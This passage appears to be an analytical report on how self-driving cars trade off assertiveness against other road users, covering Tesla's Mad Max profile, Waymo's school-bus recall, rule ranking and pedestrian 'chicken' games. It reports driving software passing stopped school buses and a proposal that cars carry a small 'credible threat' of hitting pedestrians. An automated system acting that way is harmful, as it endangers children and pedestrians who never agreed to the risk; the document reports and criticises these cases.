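That answer assumes that the driver can step in before the car does something wrong. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports that Tesla has argued it tells drivers to be ready at all times, while many drivers involved in accidents said they had no warning. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash. Tesla also counts "streaks" of driving without intervention. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* describes critics' worry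 that owners will tolerate minor violations to keep a streak going, which would undermine the supervision that the case for owner choice relies on.

### Who pays for the hurry

The argument against letting owners choose is that other people bear part of the risk without having a say. Suppose an owner drives ten miles of freeway at 80 mph instead of the permitted 65. She saves 104 seconds, but her car carries about 51% more kinetic energy, since energy rises with the square of speed, so a crash would probably be worse for everyone involved. People in nearby cars share that risk without saving any time.

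Holding the owner responsible afterwards only deals with crashes and the violations that police happen to see. She won't be penalised for making the driver behind her brake. When a profile breaks the law outright, the driver's responsibility isn't enough either. In 2022, according to Electrek, NHTSA forced Tesla to recall an earlier version of the software because it rolled through stop signs, even though human drivers were responsible for those cars too.

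Some owners are also unhappy with the arrangement. InsideEVs quotes a commenter who hides behind the mirror when the car moves too aggressively. The people around the car see a rude driver and can't tell whether she chose a pushy profile or the software just drives that way.

### The taxi driver and the hurried passenger

Defenders of Mad Max might compare the car to a taxi driver whose passenger is late for a train. Most people think it is fine for the passenger to ask the driver to hurry, and for the driver to take a quicker lane and set off promptly at green lights. The comparison is weaker when we consider who makes the request, who drives and who is responsible for the result.

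| | Taxi | Supervised Tesla | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wants to hurry | Passenger | Owner | Passenger or company |
| Who carries out the manoeuvres | Driver | Software | Software |
| Who answers for them | Mainly the driver | Mainly the owner | Mainly the company |

The taxi driver could lose her own licence, so she decides how much of the request to follow. She will hurry on an empty avenue but won't run a stop sign, even for a large tip. The Tesla's software has no licence to lose, and the owner, who does, gave it a general instruction before she knew what the road would look like. She can override the car, but she has to notice the problem and act in time, whereas a taxi driver who thinks a manoeuvre is wrong doesn't begin it.

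A request to a taxi driver also usually concerns one trip and comes with a reason, whereas an owner can leave Mad Max on all year. The comparison therefore supports a setting that drives briskly within the law when somebody is late, but that setting would be much less pushy than Mad Max as its first users described it.

If a driverless taxi speeds, Tesla can't blame an owner at the wheel. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's own robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 cars and lists four incidents and no crashes.

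### Do people program cars more kindly than they drive?

Other road users would worry less about owners choosing how their cars drive if people made considerate choices when setting up a car in advance. In five experiments with 1,225 participants, Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch found some evidence that people do (*Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines*, PNAS, 2019).

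In the main task, a social dilemma, each participant travelled in a simulated car and could turn on the air conditioning for comfort, but using it harmed the environment that all the players shared. Participants who programmed a self-driving car beforehand to make this choice cooperated more than those who made it themselves as they drove. This is a difference between group averages, so many people may still have programmed their cars selfishly.

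De Melo and his colleagues attribute the difference to how vivid the immediate reward is. Someone writing instructions for a later trip has less reason to dwell on the heat than someone sitting in a hot car, and more room to consider what would be good for the group. The researchers also found that people's earlier experience influenced how they programmed the car, and that the effect extended to a dilemma that had nothing to do with vehicles.

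These results may not apply to a Tesla owner choosing a profile. An owner who picks Mad Max is choosing a ready-made character, named after a film about violent drivers, rather than writing a rule for a dilemma that somebody has laid out for her. The release notes describe the profile as faster but don't mention how it affects anyone else. She can also change profile on the move, as Klender did, so she may choose Mad Max when she is stuck behind a lorry and late for work, which is closer to deciding in the moment than to programming. Owners who choose Mad Max may also differ from the average participant in an online experiment. The study did not offer anyone a ready-made aggressive setting, so it cannot show how many buyers would choose one or whether they would regret it.

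One of the crash surveys mentioned earlier found contrary evidence. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Science, 2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked people about crashes in which a car could save several pedestrians by sacrificing its passenger. Participants wanted other people to buy cars that would do this, but preferred to own one that would protect them. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

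These findings can be reconciled, because giving up air conditioning is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up one's life. The same person could give up some comfort in a game and still protect themselves in a hypothetical crash. Accepting a slower drive to work is much closer to giving up air conditioning, although the owner would experience a real delay every day.

### One setting for everyone, or a knob for each passenger

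Philosophers and lawyers have debated whether owners should be able to set a car's ethics, mostly with crashes in mind. In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued against giving owners this choice. They reason that if everyone may choose, each person has reason to pick a car that favours its own passengers. Even someone willing to accept an impartial car will hesitate, because owners of selfish cars would exploit it. The result is a prisoner's dilemma that leaves everybody less safe. A mandatory setting that minimises total harm would be in each person's interest, and only a binding rule can assure her that others will follow it.

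Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor took the opposite approach in *The Ethical Knob* (2017). They imagined a knob that passengers could turn from altruistic through impartial to egoistic, setting whose safety the car would favour in an unavoidable accident. The manufacturer would only have to make sure that the car carried out the choice. This allows for moral disagreement and leaves a grave decision to the passenger instead of a programmer's default, but pedestrians still have no say in the setting.

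Whether Gogoll and Müller's argument applies to ordinary traffic depends on how much each pushy driver delays the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten commuters share a road and each can choose Standard or Hurry. Hurry saves the person who chooses it 60 seconds, whatever the others do, and delays each of the other nine by 10 seconds. If all ten choose it, each gains 60 seconds and loses 90, so everyone arrives 30 seconds later than if they had all stayed in Standard. The argument then applies in full. If Hurry delays each of the others by only 5 seconds, everyone gains 15 seconds when all ten choose it, and there is no dilemma to solve. The break-even delay is about 6.7 seconds. The actual delay is probably well below that on an empty freeway at night and above it at a crowded merge, so a rule about pushiness could reasonably depend on the traffic.

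Several parts of the crash debate don't carry over to everyday driving. Contissa and his colleagues draw on the legal idea of necessity, which in some circumstances excuses people who harm others to save their own lives, but it doesn't excuse someone who is late for a meeting. Traffic law already imposes a mandatory setting on much of ordinary driving through speed limits, stop signs and right-of-way rules, whereas it has very few rules about whom to hit. A dispute about owner choice in traffic is therefore about the choices the law leaves open.

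The stakes are lower in everyday driving than in crashes, which favours letting owners choose the setting. A driver who loses three seconds to someone's Hurry setting may gain them back tomorrow, but nothing can make up for a pedestrian's death. Yet a small bias in everyday choices can be measured in a way that a preference about rare crashes cannot. The public's reluctance to buy impartial cars may carry over least of all, because people who refuse a car that might sacrifice them could well accept one that lets a bus pull out.

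The strongest argument for Gogoll and Müller's position also applies to traffic, where considerate drivers need some assurance that others won't take advantage of them. But it doesn't require one profile for everyone. A regulator could let owners choose a gentle or brisk style, including how small a gain is enough for the car to change lanes, and set the minimum weight the car must give to the drivers it makes brake. A company that runs its own fleet, as Waymo does, has to choose both the style and that weight for all its passengers.

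## Waymo's more assertive driving and the school bus recall

By late 2025 Waymo had made its whole fleet drive more assertively, and passengers could not choose a gentler setting. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article published on 2 December, collected accounts from San Francisco of cars that no longer deferred to everyone. Waymo confirmed that it had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive".

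### What people saw

In September 2025 Sophia Yen, a startup founder, was driving behind two Waymos in a two-lane tunnel when they changed lanes at the same time. She had never seen anyone change lanes there. At a four-way stop in the Pacific Heights district, a Waymo set off at the same time as the car beside it, apparently to avoid waiting its turn, and seconds later changed lanes without signalling. A pedestrian noticed a Waymo accelerate as soon as he was no longer in front of it.

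Bindley said in a WUKY radio interview, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo always used to let the other driver go first. Now a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to take its turn.

Some passengers like the change. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, was once stuck in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. Her Waymos now drive around such obstacles, though they sometimes get closer to other cars than a human driver would.

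These individual impressions don't show how often the cars behave this way. One woman had heard from a friend about a Waymo that rolled through a stop, and Waymo replied that its cars are designed to stop completely. The violation with the strongest evidence happened in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, where two police officers watched a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it.

### When caution holds other people up

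Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that overly passive cars become disruptive and that the change was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. The second reason is commercial, but the first has some merit. Suppose a Waymo gives up its turn at a four-way stop with four cars waiting behind it. The driver it lets through gains three seconds, while the Waymo and the four cars behind it lose three seconds each, or 15 in total. Hesitation can also confuse people. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for self-driving software, includes busy junctions where, for this reason, a car should prioritise making its intentions clear.

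A car that stops in the wrong place can delay emergency vehicles as well as ordinary traffic. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The ambulance had to take another route. The Texas Tribune reports that a police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within two minutes of arriving. Emergency officials said the delay had no significant effect on patient care.

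A second blockage that night lasted longer. The Austin Chronicle reports that four or five Waymos at Sixth and Guadalupe blocked a route that firefighters had set up for ambulances, and ambulances backed up behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on while the traffic light cycled repeatedly. The cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote assistance staff.

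The ambulance case supports Ludwick's claim that a stationary car can harm others, but it gives little support to his remedy. The public doesn't know why the first car stopped, because Waymo gave its account of the night to the city in confidence. The cars at Guadalupe needed to interpret a hand signal, and taking gaps more readily would not have helped them do that. A police lieutenant told the city council's committees that officers had noticed the problem since July 2023. Moving forward without interpreting the scene correctly can also make things worse. In October 2025, a Waymo drove into a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water.

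Ludwick's example of a sensible trade-off is a delivery truck blocking the lane on a street with a double yellow line. The law forbids crossing the line, but the car also shouldn't obstruct traffic, and if it waited, everyone behind it would have to wait too. So Waymos now cross the line to get past the truck, as human drivers do. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of ways to put traffic law into software, describes a similar exception that lets a car cautiously cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle.

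The San Bruno U-turn can't be excused as sparing other drivers a delay. The car could have driven on and turned somewhere legal, which would have made its trip slightly longer. Ludwick would not comment on specific violations, but the software may have missed the sign, in which case the U-turn was a mistake rather than an attempt to save time.

### How a courtesy feature sent cars past school buses

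While San Franciscans were noticing Waymo's more assertive driving, its cars elsewhere were breaking one of the strictest traffic rules in the US. When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, drivers must stop and stay stopped, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo explained what went wrong in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which notified the regulator, NHTSA, of a recall.

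The trouble came from a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Cars running this release correctly stopped or slowed for school buses, but the software then sometimes classified the car as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. To get out of the way, the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

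The courtesy feature predated the August release, but Waymo says it caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions. The filing doesn't mention the effort to make the cars more assertive, so the overlap in time is no evidence that one caused the other.

The regulator opened its own investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after media reports about a case in Atlanta. The main events were:

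| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release reaches much of the fleet |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
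| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo owns the whole fleet and had already updated it when it filed the recall, so no car had to visit a workshop. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus.

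Waymo linked the defect to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. In a letter to Waymo, the Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses, listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a Waymo drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. The two districts' counts add up to more than Waymo's 12, which suggests that some of the violations had other causes.

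### Did the fix work?

The district complained that five of its 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place. But those five cars may still have been running the old software, because Waymo was installing the fix until 17 November and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last violation to 14 November.

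Later violations don't have that explanation. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further cases on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars. An official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By March 2026 the district had issued 25 tickets.

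In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the fix was adequate. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential in its filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot tell how large the majority was.

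Waymo argues that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer says the cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week without trouble. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and Waymos account for very few of them. But a fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses Waymos and human drivers each encountered, and nobody has published those numbers.

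The district points out that about 98% of the people it ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, whereas Waymo kept getting them. This comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because a fleet registered to one owner meets far more buses than one driver does. But one effective correction after the first ticket would have applied to the whole fleet.

The district also asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the software was reliable. That would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. The district said Waymo refused. The faulty manoeuvre may have started as a courtesy to buses, but by continuing to drive at those hours, Waymo put its service ahead of the precaution the schools wanted.

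### Rules in order of rank

One way to resolve a conflict like the one behind the recall is to rank the planner's rules, so that the higher rule takes priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), from the self-driving company nuTonomy, calls a set of rules with an order of priority a rulebook. Each rule assigns a number to a possible outcome, meaning the movements of the car and everyone around it. The number is 0 if the outcome complies with the rule and rises with the severity of the violation. For example, a speed limit rule could count the seconds a car spends above the limit.

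Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule under which x is worse than y, there is a higher-ranked rule under which x is better.

Three rules are enough to model the school bus case:

- **Bus rule:** stop for a school bus with active signals. The violation is the number of seconds the car spends driving past it.
- **Courtesy rule:** do not impede priority vehicles. The violation is the number of seconds the car holds one up.
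- **Progress rule:** make progress. The violation is the number of seconds the car's own trip is delayed.

Suppose the bus will stay stopped for 30 seconds and driving past it takes 4 seconds. For each manoeuvre, the table gives three numbers, which measure its violations of the bus, courtesy and progress rules, in that order. The progress rule always ranks last.

| What the software concludes | Wait | Go | Choice if the bus rule ranks first | Choice if the courtesy rule ranks first |
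|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals on, car not in the way | 0, 0, 30 | 4, 0, 0 | Wait | Wait |
| Signals on, car in the way | 0, 30, 30 | 4, 0, 0 | Wait | Go |
| Signals off, car in the way | 0, 30, 30 | 0, 0, 0 | Go | Go |

The middle row resembles the recall. With the courtesy rule wrongly ranked first, the car drives off only if the software also mistakenly predicts that the car is in someone's way. That would explain why the older feature caused no known trouble before August. Waymo has not said that it uses a rulebook, but its description of the remedy corresponds to moving the bus rule to the top.

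The planners described earlier, which add up weighted scores, offer less protection. Suppose each second of driving past the bus adds 20 penalty points, each second of impeding the bus adds 1, and each second of delay to the trip adds 1. In the middle row, waiting adds 60 points and going adds 80, so the car waits. If the bus stands for a minute instead, waiting adds 120 points and the car goes. With the bus rule ranked first, the car would wait however long the bus stood there.

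Somebody still has to choose the ranking. In planning tests with a Renault Zoe, Censi and colleagues had the software plan a path past a stationary vehicle. When keeping to the lane ranked above keeping a distance, the path stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle. When the two rules were swapped, the path crossed the lane boundary and left more room. Their formalism also lets designers leave two rules unranked. This is useful for matters of taste, but in the middle row neither waiting nor going would then rank as better, and the planner would do whatever it does by default.

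At the time, nuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They wanted national or global regulation, after public debate, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, and would leave many of the remaining choices to manufacturers. The priority of a school bus rule would therefore be set by regulation.

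### A correct ranking and a wrong answer

The bottom row of the table is more troubling, because the car drives past the bus under either ranking. Something like this happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, reconstructs the incident from video. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles drove past. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After another vehicle had passed, an agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed.

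The car had stopped and asked for help, as a cautious designer would want. But once the software accepted the answer, the bus rule no longer applied, so the rule's rank made no difference.

Later work on rulebooks deals with part of this problem. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, notes that the original version can judge an outcome only once everyone's movements are known, whereas a planner has to choose beforehand. Wongpiromsarn therefore replaces each violation with a measure of risk:

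r_risk(τ) = max(ρ(r_τ) − γ, 0)

Here τ is the path the car may take, and r_τ is the uncertain violation that would result. The function ρ turns this uncertainty into one number, such as the average or the worst case, and γ is the amount of risk the designer tolerates.

Suppose the software estimates a 10% chance that the bus signals are on. Driving past would violate the bus rule by 0.4 seconds on average. With a tolerance of 0.1 seconds, the excess risk is 0.3 seconds, so the car waits. If the chance is 1%, the average violation is 0.04 seconds, the excess is zero, and the car may go.

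Without the tolerance, a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the top rule would outweigh any delay to the people behind, and the car would be as passive as the ones Ludwick complained about. With too generous a tolerance, the car would drive past real stop arms. The formula also can't correct the agent when it confidently answers "No" by mistake, because if that answer reduces the estimated chance to almost nothing, the car will go. A safer design might require a second check whenever the cameras and the agent disagree.

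### Ticketing a car without a driver

The officers in San Bruno could not write a ticket for the U-turn because California law required them to issue it to a licensed person. Since 1 July 2026, regulations based on a state law, Assembly Bill 1777, have allowed police to send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance" when a driverless car commits a moving violation. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then reviews the incident and investigates if necessary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

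A notice leads to this review rather than to a fixed fine. According to Jacobs in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke a manufacturer's permit if the manufacturer can't correct the problem. The DMV can also limit where a fleet drives and how fast. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. They must also be able to clear their cars from a designated emergency area within two minutes of an instruction. The two-minute deadline would have been relevant at Sixth and Guadalupe, although the minutes that officers spent waving at the cars might not have counted towards it.

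The Texas case shows that ordinary fines have little effect on a company. Austin's school district mails its tickets to the registered owner, and Waymo paid each one on time. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, puts each ticket at $300, so 25 tickets come to $7,500. One ticket might change a human driver's habits, but for a company of Waymo's size the total is trivial, and a threat to its permit is much more serious.

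California's approach also has weaknesses. The DMV has to judge whether a correction has worked, which can take a long time. A year after Waymo installed its school bus fix, federal regulators were still asking whether it had worked. Police can issue a notice only for a violation, so they cannot report driving that is lawful but unfair.

It is unclear whether police have issued any notices. The DMV used its power over permits to ban the cars from freeways in November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Nothing published so far connects that order to a police notice.

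## Pedestrians at the crosswalk: a car that always stops

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse encounters between pedestrians and self-driving cars. Pedestrians hold back from human drivers because a human might run them over, but they have no such reason to hold back from a car that always stops. The Register (2016), which covered the paper when it first appeared, explains that pedestrians would either know this already or soon find out. They could then cross wherever and whenever they liked.

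### The crosswalk game

The encounter is a game of chicken. In this example, which uses invented payoffs, whoever yields loses 1 through delay, even if the other side also yields, and each side loses 1,000 in a crash. The first number in each cell is the car's payoff and the second is the pedestrian's.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car yields** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **Car goes** | 0, −1 | −1,000, −1,000 |

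The game has two stable outcomes in which one side goes and the other yields. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side goes with a probability that makes going and yielding equally good for the other. If the car goes with probability q, the pedestrian loses 1 by yielding and an average of 1,000q by going. These are equal when q is 1/1,000. The same calculation for the car gives a probability of 1/1,000 for the pedestrian, so both go, and collide, once in a million encounters. In 99.8% of encounters both yield and each loses 1. A rule about who goes first would halve their combined average loss, whichever side it favoured.

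Real self-driving cars get into similar stand-offs. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes earlier research on a "halting problem", in which a self-driving car stops for no obvious reason, seems to be waiting for someone, and then starts moving just as the other driver does.

If the pedestrian knows that the car will always stop, she loses nothing by going and 1 by waiting, so her best reply is always to go. The car's best reply to someone who always goes is to yield, so neither would do better by changing strategy. Going is still her better choice as long as she thinks the chance that the car won't stop is below 1/1,000.

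To count on a car stopping, a pedestrian needs to know that it drives itself, a condition that The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* takes from Millard-Ball's paper. If she can't tell which cars drive themselves, and one human driver in ten would fail to stop, the chance that a car won't stop for her stays above 1/1,000 until human drivers make up less than 1% of the traffic. Waymo's robotaxis already meet this condition because the sensors on their roofs make them easy to recognise.

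### Gridlock or quieter streets

Millard-Ball drew two predictions from this, according to UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time. City neighbourhoods could become more oriented towards walking, because pedestrians would no longer have to fear traffic. Self-driving cars could also prove less popular than expected, because their strategic disadvantage would slow them in cities. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagined 2050, with self-driving cars the norm and Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix gridlocked.

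How bad the delay gets depends heavily on the number of pedestrians. If people arrive at random at a rate of λ per second and a car needs a clear gap of T seconds, its average wait is

(e^(λT) − 1)/λ − T

With a gap of 5 seconds, and if nobody ever waits for the car, the results are:

| One pedestrian arrives every | Average wait for the car |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 17 seconds |
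| 1 second | 142 seconds |

A car that always stops for pedestrians loses almost no time on a quiet residential street, but outside a busy station it may wait more than two minutes at one crossing while other cars queue behind it. The predicted gridlock is therefore plausible in city centres but implausible in most other places.

The process may also limit itself. If passengers give up on self-driving cars downtown and go back to human drivers, stepping into the road becomes dangerous again and pedestrians hold back. Millard-Ball's 2050 scenario requires nearly all the cars in a busy area to be self-driving.

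### A threat short of a collision

The table gives each side a single choice, but a car and a pedestrian approach each other over several seconds and watch what the other does. Fox, Camara and colleagues modelled this in 2018 with a game called Sequential Chicken. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), a review of the field, mentions laboratory experiments in which people played the game against each other.

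Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, explain how it works. The model divides both paths into boxes. On every turn, each side chooses at the same moment to go slow, which covers one box, or fast, which covers two. If they reach the crossing point together, both pay a crash cost, which the model expresses in seconds so that it can be compared directly with lost time. The value v of a position, with y boxes left for the car and x for the pedestrian at turn t, depends on the four positions that could follow:

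| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | v(y−1, x−1, t+1) | v(y−1, x−2, t+1) |
| **Car fast** | v(y−2, x−1, t+1) | v(y−2, x−2, t+1) |

A computer works backwards from the final positions, whose values are known. When the two sides are far apart, each has only a small chance of slowing down. This chance rises as they get closer, approaching one half because the model doesn't let either side stop completely. At the last point where they can still avoid a crash, both slowing is as bad as both going fast, so exactly one of them has to slow. Once one side slows alone, the tie is broken and the other goes first.

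The argument depends on both sides always keeping some chance, however small, of not yielding. If the car always yields, the pedestrian can go fast every time without risk. She never slows down, nor does the next person, and the car gives way to each in turn. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

Soni and Fox suggest that, instead of threatening a collision, a car could impose a much smaller penalty by entering a pedestrian's personal space. For waiting to be worthwhile in the crosswalk game, the probability of the penalty multiplied by its severity must be at least 1, the severity of the delay. If a crash has a severity of 1,000, a chance of 1/1,000 is enough. If a pedestrian would accept a delay of 4 to avoid a car stopping uncomfortably close, the car has to do this to one in four of the people who step out, which injures nobody but affects far more people than the crashes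 would.

Soni and Fox tested the model with 27 volunteers, who each made 20 crossings in front of a small research vehicle. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a person on board could cut the power at any time. The volunteers had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them by a similar factor to the vehicle. The pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts. The experimenter started the vehicle closer each time a pedestrian won and further away each time one lost, which pushed the results towards an even split, so the figure doesn't predict who would win on a street.

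Between about 4 metres and 1 metre from the crossing point, the volunteers became more likely to slow down, roughly as the model predicts. The model best fitted their behaviour when it treated a crash as only as bad as a 3-second delay, though anyone would accept a far longer delay to avoid being run over. The volunteers may have been avoiding the discomfort of a near miss, as Soni and Fox suggest, or they may have trusted the person with the power switch. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

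The operator on board had to make three emergency stops. Each of the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and wouldn't have been so aggressive if no operator had been on board. Three incidents are weak evidence, but they match the behaviour Millard-Ball predicted from people who are sure a vehicle will stop.

### Frightening people on purpose

Fox defended the idea in his reply to a British consultation, which the Scottish Law Commission published. He argued that a vehicle will make no progress at all unless it can carry out a "credible threat" to hit people or harm them in some other way. As with nuclear weapons, it would almost never carry out the threat, but its program would have to include a small probability of doing so.

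Even a small chance that the car doesn't stop adds up across a fleet. If the car and the pedestrian each go with a probability of 1/1,000, a fleet that meets a million contested crossings a day hits one person a day on average. The company would have accepted these collisions in advance, unlike a human driver who loses patience at a crosswalk and makes a bad decision on the spot.

A threat also works only on people who notice it and can react. DeafblindUK told the consultation that edging forward would be acceptable only if the car's sensors could stop it before any contact with people who are deaf, blind or unable to move out of the way. Small children can't respond to incentives either. A credible threat could not have made a two-year-old get up faster when she fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father in August 2026. A Waymo stopped within 13 feet of her. Maxwell (2026),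 in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reports that the father thought the car had nearly run her over, while Waymo said it would not have hit her.

There is also a commercial worry. Fox told the Commissions about informal conversations with a car maker known for an assertive, masculine brand. The company had shown some interest in making its cars' behaviour in these encounters match the brand's character.

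The best defence is that human drivers already creep towards people who dawdle in the road, and most pedestrians expect some danger if they step in front of a moving car. The law firm Mills & Reeve argued that it would not be wrong for people to expect the same danger from a self-driving car when they step out where they shouldn't. Passengers and everyone stuck behind them also have a fair claim to get through eventually.

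This defence is somewhat convincing where the car has the right of way, as long as it can always stop before touching anyone. It fails at a marked crosswalk, where the law gives pedestrians the right to go first, so a pedestrian who does so is not exploiting the car.

### Do pedestrians take advantage?

The field evidence is mixed, and very little of it comes from places where self-driving cars are common. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) reviews two earlier studies. In one, by Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016), most people who met a car that seemed to have no driver stepped out in front of it without hesitation, though they were more careful if it drove aggressively. The other, by Jayaraman and colleagues (2020), found no discernible difference in how pedestrians dealt with driverless and human-driven cars. The first result is consistent with Millard-Ball's argument,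 but people also step out without hesitation in front of human drivers who are visibly slowing down.

More recent figures suggest that pedestrians are more cautious around automated vehicles. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026), pedestrians gave way in 46.07% of close encounters with automated vehicles and 37.15% of those with human-driven ones. The paper attributes the difference to greater vigilance around unfamiliar machines. But it counts a pedestrian as yielding when she slowed or stepped back while the vehicle carried on with minimal braking, so the higher figure could also mean that the automated vehicles braked less readily.

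*Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) examined 23 cases in which pedestrians hesitated in front of a car turning left, 14 with human drivers and 9 with automated vehicles. Nine is a lot considering how few automated vehicles the dataset contained, but the paper gives no rate per encounter. It suggests that the automated cars' smooth, steady speed may have contributed to the hesitation. A human driver who brakes visibly near the stop line shows pedestrians that they can cross, a cue they don't get from a car that barely changes speed.

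The clearest complaints about exploitation are about other drivers. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), riders said their robotaxis kept letting others go first and other cars dared to cut in front. One said nobody in a hurry would choose such a car. This matches Millard-Ball's prediction about the appeal of self-driving cars, although a few riders' impressions can't show how often other drivers take advantage of robotaxis.

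### Do the cars stop?

Pedestrians can exploit a car that always stops only if such cars exist, and there is some evidence that Waymo's did not always stop even before the company made them more assertive. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a test that Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, described in December 2024. Fowler filmed himself stepping onto a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco, looking at the approaching Waymo and waiting to see whether it stopped. More than a dozen failed to do so within a week, sometimes while he was standing on a small median halfway across.

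Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars stopped for Fowler only about 30% of the time, although California law requires drivers to stop. Waymo replied that its cars consider various factors before stopping. Fowler and the experts he consulted thought the cars should put pedestrians' safety ahead of imitating human drivers.

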